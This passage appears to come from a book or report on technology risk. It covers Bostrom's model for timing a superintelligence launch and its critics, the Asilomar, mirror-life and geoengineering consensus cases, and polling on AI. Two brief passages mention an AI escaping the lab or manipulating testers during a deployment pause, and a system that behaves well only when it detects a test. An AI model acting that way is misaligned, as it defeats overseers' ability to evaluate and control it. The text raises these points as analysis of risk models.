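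Superintelligence might also make life better. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as now, the discounted waits would fall to zero at a 20 per cent risk and to 6.7 years at a 50 per cent risk. But at that discount rate and pace of safety progress, no improvement, however large, justifies launching at once if the risk is above about 34 per cent, because people would still want to improve their chances of reaching such a good future.

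Bostrom also allows for caution, noting that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although the two outcomes balance in the simple model. He therefore gives each added year slightly less weight than the one before, at a rate taken from studies of how people value length of life. The best wait then becomes 1.1 years at an initial risk of 20 per cent and 8.4 years at 50 per cent.

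This adjustment is milder than it sounds, because under the same formula, without discounting, it would still be worth accepting a 93 per cent chance of death for a 7 per cent chance of 1,400 years of life. Researchers fitted the formula to choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it describes how people would value a thousand extra years.

The best launch date also differs between people. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, no discounting and an initial risk of 50 per cent, someone who expects to live eight more years should want to launch immediately, while someone who expects to live sixty more should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier date, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. He considers and rejects the view that it matters most for everyone to reach about seventy,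 which would favour a later date.

### Pausing after the system exists

The calculation so far assumes that safety research advances at a constant pace. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once researchers had the system to study, so he divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until someone could deploy superintelligence, and the second is a deliberate pause before anyone does.

In his scenarios, research removes 5 or 10 per cent of the risk each year during the first phase. In the second phase, it removes risk at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, which eliminates almost half of the risk over those 16 months. The rate then falls to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and to 2 per cent after that.

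The best pause is usually short. If the system were ready today, the best pause would be 1.3 years at a 20 per cent risk and 6.3 years at an 80 per cent risk. In most scenarios where the system is still years away, the best pause is between a few months and about a year and a half, because some of the safety work happens before the pause starts.

Bostrom's advice is to develop the system quickly and then take time over deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is ten years away, the risk of launching today would be 20 per cent, and research removes 5 per cent of the risk a year until the system is ready. If people could develop the system at once, the best plan in the model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The risk at launch would be about 10.5 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent under the best plan on the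 ordinary schedule, but the benefits would come almost nine years sooner.

That advice depends on the assumed burst of progress. The assumption is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from sketches of it, but there is no direct evidence for it because nobody has had such a system to study. The model also includes the system's danger only at launch. If the system could copy itself out of the laboratory or manipulate the people testing it, the pause would carry part of the same risk, and hurrying to reach it would be less attractive. The plan also requires a developer that has just won a race to stop voluntarily when it has the most to lose by stopping.

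### Safety tests

A fixed launch date makes sense only if people know the risk. Bostrom therefore adds a version in which they don't know it at first and treat 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 per cent as equally likely. They run a test each time research has removed another fifth of the risk. A system's chance of failing the test equals its current risk, so one with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five.

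When the first test takes place, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 40 per cent. A pass lowers it to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. Such a test cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but several failures in a row are a strong sign that the system is very dangerous.

When tests are available, people do better by following a rule than by fixing a launch date in advance. Under the rule, they launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Testing always increases the expected benefit in the model, but only by a small percentage, because the tests are infrequent and weak. But testing adds no benefit if the people in charge would launch even after a failure.

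The model also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. A system that recognised when it was being tested and behaved well only then would pass more often than its risk justified, and each pass would make people too confident in its safety.

### Objections to the model

The arithmetic behind the 97 per cent threshold would also justify a monstrous plan. Suppose a government could kill 97 of every 100 people to extend the lives of the other three to 1,400 years. The victims would lose 3,880 years of life between them and the survivors would gain 4,080, so the plan would pass because average life expectancy would rise. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his model can stand for the share of the population expected to die.

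One reply is that deliberately killing people is different from running a risk that everyone shares. Another is that the killings would end some people's lives and give others centuries of life, while everyone in the gamble has the same fate. Both are good reasons to reject the killings, but neither shows that the gamble is acceptable. The gamble is worse in one respect, because only it can end in extinction.

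Bostrom claims only that launching below the threshold raises life expectancy, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. The threshold is therefore a recommendation only for someone who thinks average life expectancy is all that matters.

The model gives no weight to people who would be born later, although Bostrom's own "Astronomical Waste" had made them the main reason for caution. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) shows how much this omission matters. As Bostrom summarises it, Binder weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that builds up while humanity waits. On this account, humanity should launch once the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the rate of background risk.

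The rule resembles Bostrom's, but the background risk is now the loss of humanity's future rather than an individual's death. Suppose other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered plagues, carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. If safety work cuts the risk from superintelligence by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until that risk has fallen below 1 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. If the background risk were 1 per cent a year, the wait would be about eight years.

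A compromise between the two views may require less sacrifice than the difference in dates suggests. With an initial risk of 50 per cent and the same rate of progress, the best wait for people now alive is 9.4 years. If they waited 20 years instead, their life expectancy would be about a tenth lower, but the chance of extinction at launch would fall from 19 to 6 per cent. Someone who cares mainly about living people and a little about later ones could reasonably choose the longer wait.

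Nobody has measured how much of the risk a year of safety research removes, and Bostrom doesn't claim to have. He uses rates from zero to 99 per cent a year to see what would follow. This is a reasonable way to explore a model, but it lets a reader get almost any answer by choosing a rate.

The model also takes the rate of safety progress as given, but that rate depends on how many people work on safety and what they are allowed to study. If progress is slow, a society can spend more on safety research, as Jones's calculations suggest it might, instead of concluding that it may as well launch. A badly designed pause could also slow this research by cutting researchers off from the most capable systems.

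The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's model measures people's welfare but leaves out most of their preferences. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, or 20 per cent, or even 1 per cent, for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many also care about what happens after their deaths. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent, and that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

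Part of this is hard to answer. Bostrom suggests that people's wish to spare their grandchildren and their wish to save their parents roughly cancel out, but he considers only relatives who are already alive. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people still value the life they have left, which if anything suggests that they would not risk it for a chance at a longer one.

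A defender could say that people judge unfamiliar trade-offs badly, and that a patient who dreads surgery may still be better off having it. Häggström anticipates this argument and calls it paternalism. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent and the operation puts only that patient at risk.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a convenient excuse, since he can always say that he was only exploring one point of view. The accusation is harsh, because the paper names its point of view in the title and sets out its limits. The worry behind it is fairer, since a slogan about moving swiftly to harbour is easier to repeat than the assumptions that support it.

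### Inputs that reverse the result

In every row of the table below, safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The last row uses Binder's rule and the others use Bostrom's.

| Change to the model | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% | 15% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
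| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 25% | None | 6.7 years |
| Death rate before launch halved | 10% | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |
| Only 20 years of life gained | 6% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| Only extinction counts, with a background risk of 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

Halving the death rate before launch has a large effect, and it is the change people have the most power to bring about. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a much longer wait and that narrower AI might help to find one, though he doesn't estimate how likely this is. The specialised systems and research assistants described earlier deliver part of the benefit directly and, by keeping people alive for longer, reduce the losses from waiting for the rest.

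The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch could leave people alive under a permanent tyranny or in lasting misery, the acceptable risk would be lower and the best wait longer in every row. The size of these changes would depend on the probability of such an outcome and how bad it would be compared with death, neither of which the model includes.

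## How experts conclude that a route is not ready

Bostrom's and Binder's models both start from a numerical estimate of the risk. With a new technology, only a few specialists can judge whether such an estimate is plausible, so a verdict of "not yet" usually begins with a meeting of those specialists. The result depends a good deal on how the meeting is set up.

Government advisers and scientific academies have authority as convenors of an expert group but tend to act late. Researchers who are already worried act sooner, but they start with a conclusion. The convenor then chooses the group's members. People who build a technology know what it can do, but experts on what it could damage often work in other fields, such as ecology or medicine, and are easy to leave out.

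A technical assessment written before the meeting helps, because it gives doubters particular claims to attack. Without one, participants tend to follow whoever is most eminent. Organisers also decide how to record dissent. They can hold a vote, print objections under the objectors' names, or publish an agreed text that mentions no disagreement. Readers of such a text can't tell whether the dissenters changed their minds or didn't attend.

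The group must also decide exactly what to call premature. A narrow finding forgoes few benefits, and more members will vote for it. But if it covers only the dangerous step and the work just before it, researchers can still do most of the work that leads to that step.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people. Berg could not rule out harm, so he shelved the experiment.

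In 1973, biologists at a research conference wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences about the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* in July 1974. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had just developed the most practical version of the method. The signatories asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until somebody had assessed the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

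About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. Most were molecular biologists, but there were also a few lawyers, and journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Three working groups had drafted reports in advance, with very little data on the hazards.

The participants did not agree at first. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end without new rules. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that provisional advice would become law. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed weakening the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. Safety would then depend less on sealed rooms and careful habits. On the last evening, the lawyers explained what a court might do to a researcher whose microbes made a technician ill, and several people who were there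 thought this made the participants focus. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a show of hands in the morning, when only a handful voted against it.

The statement replaced the pause with four levels of risk (minimal, low, moderate and high) and recommended matching containment for each. Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature needed little more than a lab coat and ordinary care, while work with animal viruses needed weakened bacteria and at least moderate containment. Experiments with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens were to wait, whatever the laboratory, as were cultures of more than ten litres if the product might be harmful.

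The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned this into somewhat stricter guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and separate levels for how weakened the bacteria had to be. At the middle level, no more than one cell in 100 million was to preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. The rules bound only researchers with federal funding, though most companies followed them voluntarily.

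Specialists in infectious disease, who had been scarce at Asilomar, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also carried out one of the feared experiments in a maximum-containment laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. In results published in 1979, the bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only the lowest containment or had no special requirements, and case-by-case review had replaced the outright prohibitions.

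The caution hindered some research. A Harvard team that wanted to work with the human insulin gene in 1978 had to go to Porton Down, a British biological defence site, to find a suitable laboratory, and because of contamination it ended up with the rat gene instead. The company Genentech made its insulin gene chemically, which the rules treated more leniently, and was the first to produce human insulin this way. American regulators approved its insulin in 1982, so the restrictions probably did little to delay the first big medical benefit.

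Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter, and the signatories did overestimate the danger. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and the way to find out was to run small, contained trials of the kind that make waiting worthwhile. The scale also made it possible to lower containment for one class of experiment as new evidence came in, without reopening the argument about all of them.

### Mirror life

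Proteins and DNA are "handed", meaning each could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would be an organism built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) argued that a mirror bacterium might escape much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise many molecules by their shape and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the reverse shape. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

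The group did its technical work before asking for support. It released a 299-page report with the warning, with contributions from immunologists, plant scientists and ecologists as well as synthetic biologists. Most of the 38 say they started out sceptical, and some had held mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. A warning deserves more weight when the people giving it have abandoned their own project. Still, most of the group gave up little, since the organism was at least a decade away and they could continue the rest of their research.

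They recommend that nobody create mirror life, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This includes versions with built-in safeguards, because evolution or human error could defeat the safeguards and somebody else could build a version without them. Treatments would not be enough either, because nobody could deliver them to whole ecosystems.

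Adamala and colleagues did not need a precise probability of harm, because they thought refusing would forgo very little benefit. In the earlier example of a technology that brings either a benefit of 100 or a harm of 300, going ahead has a positive expected value if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If the benefit is only 1, that limit falls to about 0.3 per cent. People can then disagree widely about the chance of harm and still agree not to go ahead, as long as all their estimates are above the limit.

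Making mirror organisms would add little benefit because nearly everything people want from mirror biology comes from single molecules. These last longer in the body because enzymes have trouble breaking them down, and they provoke weaker immune reactions. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an opinion article by members of a university that co-hosted a meeting on the subject, gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients built almost entirely from mirror-image amino acids. More than twenty approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. Mirror molecules cannot multiply, so an accident stays about as large as the amount spilled. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) likewise says mirror molecules are "not a focus of concern", though they may carry some risk.

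Chemists may be less able to make enough of these molecules without a mirror organism than the warning suggests. WHO says that better chemical methods could meet medical needs. But the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) describes a January 2025 meeting under the British government's chief scientific adviser, where experts noted that chemists cannot yet produce some of the promising molecules at scale. The experts called this a key motive for developing mirror organisms. If chemists never overcame this limit, patients would lose more from a refusal to develop the organism than the 38 scientists assumed.

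### How the mirror-life finding spread

In February 2025, researchers met at Asilomar to discuss mirror life, fifty years after the first Asilomar meeting. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create it "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", some signatories report in Think Global Health. Further meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

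The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a two-day workshop held in Washington in September 2025, is a good example of how to record dissent. It attributes each conclusion to a named speaker and states that these conclusions are not a consensus. One participant thought that making a mirror version of a certain cell component might be a red line. Another thought it was too early to choose any measures for reducing the risk. A third reported that views about the threat varied and that there was too little evidence to settle them.

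In 2026, official bodies took up the warning. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of a self-replicating mirror organism as extraordinarily high. It called for a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and backed a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Straits Times.

The United States acted through its research budget, as it had in 1976. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dates the new policy to 28 July. The policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which mostly means work that makes germs more harmful. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) lists the creation of mirror organisms in a prohibited category. The training organisation CITI Program notes that the policy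 does not forbid privately funded work. Experts quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) feared that it would also stop carefully regulated research that protects public health, but they were objecting to its effect on gain-of-function work in general.

Three days later, the research organisation RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. In it, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the United States to approach other scientific powers first, especially China, and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. They favour openness because the materials and skills are already spread around the world and secret work would make rivals suspicious. They also warn against relying on rules that tighten as the danger grows, since there may be few signs that somebody is close to succeeding.

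These endorsements add more political support than biological evidence. WHO relies heavily on the 2024 warning, and Kalra and colleagues treat the experts' concern as sufficient reason to plan. The Washington workshop took place at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisory committee consists of eleven of the warning's authors. Counting the endorsements as separate confirmations would mean counting much of the same evidence several times.

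### Doubts about the danger and the line

Some scientists think the risk is overstated. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes one expert who does not take the threat seriously because nobody has come close to making a mirror organism. That is a reason not to hurry, but it is not evidence about what the organism would do. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, makes the better point in the same article that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable, competitive or stable outside tightly controlled conditions.

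The British roundtable gave more specific reasons for doubt. The mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also stop it from invading cells, and most of the chiral nutrients around it would have the wrong handedness. Some existing antibiotics would work against an infection. The participants did not know what the combined result of these effects would be, and they noted that even slight growth inside the body could be harmful.

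The 2024 authors concede much of this. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in their technical report. They claim only that they cannot rule out a catastrophe, and critics can fairly reply that this is true of many things. But under Steel's test of consistency, if "cannot rule out" is enough to condemn mirror bacteria, the same standard must apply to the ban. To use it against the ban, someone would have to describe a comparable catastrophe that could follow from never making the bacteria, and so far nobody has offered a plausible one.

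Deciding where research should stop is harder to defend than concluding that the route is not ready. Adamala and colleagues would also stop people from making certain precursors, and some scientists would set the limit earlier still, at the component discussed in Washington. An earlier limit gives more warning but restricts more useful research. The British participants wanted limits to exempt small therapeutic molecules, and said that stopping all mirror-life research would compromise the country's ability to manage the risks. The Straits Times article proposes closer scrutiny at each stage instead of a single limit. This would protect drug research, but it depends on early signs that Kalra and colleagues do not expect to see.

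By late 2026, no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the European Union, the United States and China had earlier funded projects to make one, some as recently as 2019. The American funding rules were due to take effect in mid-November. That month, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) put the organism ten to thirty years away. There was no binding global prohibition and no agreement about precursors. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that few people outside the field had heard of the subject.

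### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Experts have discussed it for longer than mirror life, but they agree about it much less. In 2010, scientists returned to Asilomar to write rules for research on climate intervention, but they produced only general principles and no scale of experiments.

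In an open letter in January 2022, Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, and more than sixty other scholars called for an international non-use agreement under which governments would refuse public funding for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments, grant no patents and never deploy it. In February 2023, more than sixty scientists, among them the climate scientist James Hansen, published an open letter supporting research, including small outdoor experiments, but did not endorse deployment.

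Both groups therefore oppose deployment today. But the first group's letter comes close to ruling it out permanently, while the second group calls for the research needed to decide.

Official advice has mostly taken the second position on deployment. An expert panel of the UN Environment Programme concluded in *One Atmosphere* (2023) that large-scale use was not warranted and would be unwise, but added that this view might change if countries did too little about emissions. In December 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment, with a review of the evidence every five to ten years.

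The most heated dispute is about outdoor research. Harvard scientists planned a balloon experiment that would eventually have released at most about two kilograms of mineral dust. The first flight, planned for 2021 in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and environmental groups objected. The operator called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

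Two kilograms of dust could not have harmed anyone, but opponents were concerned about where such experiments lead. They argue that research creates a lobby for deployment, weakens the pressure to cut emissions and prepares a technology that no institution could govern fairly. Large-scale deployment would also have to continue for decades, because stopping suddenly would bring back the warming it had masked within years. Supporters of research reply that a desperate government may deploy the technology anyway, and that the world would be safer if somebody had already found out what goes wrong. More data on particles would not resolve the disagreement, which is about how governments will behave.

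At the start of 2026, solar geoengineering had no treaty of its own and no international body that both camps accepted. A Swiss proposal for a UN expert group had failed in 2024, partly because African governments preferred a non-use agreement. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was funding a research programme of about £57 million that allowed for a few small outdoor experiments, and a private company, Stardust, had raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles. Without an agreed finding, each funder was deciding for itself what work was acceptable.

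### Experts as judges of their own field

Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relationship between science and politics, think Asilomar is a bad model. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), written with Krishanu Saha, they argued that the biologists there decided what counted as a risk before anyone else had a say. The meeting dealt with laboratory accidents. Its organisers deliberately set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, and it paid little attention to the planned release of engineered organisms. Asilomar had prepared nobody for the public fight over the environment and seed ownership that followed when engineered crops reached the fields two decades later.

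Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium. The decision to lift it deserves more suspicion, because biologists acted against their own interest when they stopped their experiments but stood to gain when they declared the work safe enough to resume. Stanford had applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method in November 1974, between the letter that called for the moratorium and the meeting that ended it, and the patent later earned more than $200 million.

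Part of this criticism also applies to mirror life. The 2024 warning recommends no new restrictions on most mirror molecules and says that much of the work on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. Many of its authors do that kind of research. They may well be right. The British roundtable agreed about the molecules, but two of its twelve participants, Greg Winter and Yizhi Cai, had signed the warning.

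Berg defended Asilomar in *Meetings that changed the world* (2008). He thought that its openness had won the public's trust, and that publicly funded scientists should raise such concerns early, before companies dominate a field. A narrow question is also easier to answer. Asilomar produced a usable scale in four days, whereas the debate over solar geoengineering has covered justice, politics and the fate of climate policy without producing rules that both sides accept.

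Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different findings. Specialists are the right people to judge whether a bacterium could survive outside a laboratory, but they have no special authority to decide whether a benefit is worth a risk that other people would share. The genome-editing summits of the following decades faced the same difficulty. A narrow meeting does little harm if its organisers state what they left out, but Asilomar's critics are right that its later admirers often forgot to mention what it had omitted.

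### Signs of a real consensus

| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convened the experts | A national academy, through biologists in the field | Worried researchers, then academies and governments | Many bodies, none acceptable to everyone |
| Written assessment | Working papers with little data | A 299-page report | Several official reviews |
| What they called premature | Listed experiments | Making a mirror organism | Deployment and, for some, any outdoor test |
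| What could continue | Most experiments, with matching containment | Work on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells | Computer modelling, with outdoor tests in dispute |
| Who gave something up | Berg and others who paused their own work | Adamala and others who had wanted a mirror cell | Hardly anyone on either side |
| What would change the finding | Better data on hazards, or better containment | Convincing evidence that it would not be severely dangerous | Conditions in some reviews, none in the non-use letter |
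| Result | Guidelines within 16 months, looser ones within three years of that | Agreement on the organism, not on precursors | Little agreement beyond "not now" on deployment |

An agreement means more if people who opposed it took part. Watson and Lederberg argued against the rules at Asilomar and lost in front of their colleagues, so nobody could say later that the organisers had excluded the objections. The mirror-life group's agreement is weaker in this respect. Its members say they began as sceptics, but all 38 signed, and doubters such as Robinson spoke to a journalist instead. The workshop in Washington partly made up for this. A survey of AI researchers cannot meet this standard, however large it is, because the respondents never have to answer one another.

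Agreement among experts is also more convincing if some of them have given up something they wanted. Outsiders can check this fairly easily by asking what each signatory was working on before and after signing. They should also ask who gains, since a warning can attract grants and a strict rule can keep out newcomers.

Outsiders can test the finding if the experts publish their reasons, but not if they publish only a list of names. In the debate over solar geoengineering, each side could find about sixty names. The mirror-life report is long and heavily hedged, but it gives its reasons, so a critic can say which step is wrong.

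Finally, experts should say what evidence would change their conclusion, and someone must be able to gather it. The biologists of 1974 asked for better evidence about hazards, and five years later NIH could supply some of it from experiments on mice in a sealed laboratory. With mirror life, the British participants thought that nobody would understand many of the risks unless the organism existed. Because the experts' conclusion is that nobody should build it, the condition could be impossible to meet. But Adamala and colleagues say researchers could study how immune systems react to mirror molecules without building any organism, and participants in the Washington workshop listed this among the open questions. Strong immune reactions to those molecules would weaken the case for the ban. If researchers found such reactions and Adamala and colleagues did not revise their estimate at all, there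 would be reason to doubt that evidence could ever have changed their conclusion.

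## How the public's consent is sought and measured

Two people can accept the same estimate of a technology's risk and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking, because they stand to gain and lose different amounts. In Bostrom's model, someone with few years left to live should want to launch superintelligence sooner than a young person should, and no expert can tell them whose interests should come first.

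Developers weigh a technology's risks against its benefits whether or not the public has consented. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and claims that the vast majority of people would refuse the trade. The evidence for this claim about public opinion depends on who asks the question and how.

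### Five ways of asking

| Instrument | Whose views count | What participants learn | Who must act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample of one or two thousand people | Little beyond the question itself | Nobody |
| Referendum | Everyone who votes | Whatever the campaigns tell them | The government, if the vote is binding |
| Consensus conference | About 15 lay volunteers | Two weekends of preparation, then several days with experts | Nobody |
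| Citizens' assembly or jury | Usually 20 to a few hundred people, partly picked by lot | Days or weeks of evidence and discussion | Usually nobody |
| Legislature | All voters, through their representatives | What advisers, hearings and lobbyists tell members | The government and the courts |

Referendums can have the most force. In 1978, Austria had already built its first nuclear power station, but 50.5 per cent of voters rejected it and it never opened. But whoever writes the options has a lot of power over the result. In 1980, Swedish voters chose among three proposals that all promised to phase out nuclear power, so nobody could vote to keep it. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date, and Sweden still has reactors running.

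The Danish Board of Technology, an advisory body to parliament, began holding consensus conferences in 1987. To address the problem of who sets the questions, it had a lay panel choose them, cross-examine experts in public and write a joint report. A 1989 panel opposed irradiating food other than dried spices, and parliament largely agreed. However, a panel of fifteen volunteers is too small to represent a country, and the need to agree on a text can hide how many members had doubts.

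Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery to reduce the influence of people who volunteer because they already care about the issue. They are no longer unusual. Hélène Landemore (2023), a political theorist at Yale University, cites an OECD report that found close to 600 cases in which a random sample of citizens studied an issue and made recommendations.

Only a legislature can both debate a question and turn its answer into law. In 2015, the British House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 to allow mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small part of an egg's DNA to prevent inherited disease. Several years of expert reviews and public consultation informed the vote. But a parliament represents only one country, and voters choose its members for many reasons besides their views on one technology.

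### The British jury on embryo editing

In September 2022, 21 people with personal experience of genetic disease met as a jury for four days near Cambridge. British law forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The jurors had to say whether there were "any circumstances" in which a government should consider changing the law to allow editing for serious genetic conditions.

Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) describes how the organisers chose the jurors. Patient groups advertised the jury, 95 eligible people applied, and a random number generator picked names within quotas meant to reflect patients at genetics clinics more than the country as a whole. Three-quarters of the places were for women, who attend these clinics more often, and half were for people from ethnic minorities. The organisers also favoured people who had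 considered preimplantation diagnosis, in which doctors test embryos and implant one without the disease.

Jurors heard from experts and received a handbook, *UK citizens' jury on genome editing* (Costa, Patch and colleagues, 2022), which an oversight group had approved. The University of Canberra and KU Leuven supplied independent evaluators.

The jury voted 17 to 4 in favour and attached 15 recommendations. The jurors said editing should be available only where there is no alternative, for example because preimplantation diagnosis has failed. They said the government should draw up a clear framework for deciding which conditions qualify, offer the treatment through the public health service, and protect from discrimination both edited people and families who refuse editing. They opposed any use for enhancement. A minority could not support editing at present because of the inequalities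 that disabled people already face.

The question made it easy to vote yes, since a juror who would allow editing for only one rare disease could agree that the government should "consider" it. The organisers also told jurors to assume that editing would be perfectly accurate, which let them concentrate on the ethics and left the technical risk to specialists. The vote therefore does not show what error rate patients would accept, which is the hardest part of deciding whether editing is ready to use.

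The 21 patients on the jury cannot represent the public, and the organisers did not claim they could. Even if the jurors had been a purely random sample of patients, 17 votes out of 21 would be consistent with support of anywhere from about 58 to 95 per cent among all patients.

Nobody had to act on the citizens' jury's vote. The organisers said they would share the report with policymakers, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Citizens' jury votes for government to begin serious discussion*. Marquardt's (2023) entry in a database of public participation, *UK Citizens' Jury on Genome Editing*, lists changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, but none in policy. The jury's conditions are probably more useful than its vote, because a legislator could write them into a bill.

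### Polls on slowing AI

The Future of Life Institute organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence and published a poll alongside it. The institute gave 2,000 American adults a short description of terms such as "superhuman AI" before asking for their views. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

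The 64 per cent therefore combines "not yet" with "never". Another 31 per cent chose neither that answer nor the one chosen by 5 per cent. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts all of the 31 per cent as opposing a race.

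Pollsters with no stake in the statement asked related questions in 2026. The table gives the wording and results that Hendrix (2026) collected in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

| Pollster and dates | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly" or too slowly, or its pace is about right | 59% too quickly |
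| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Whether companies should stop or slow down "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI technology is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough" or about right | 64% too fast |
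| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |

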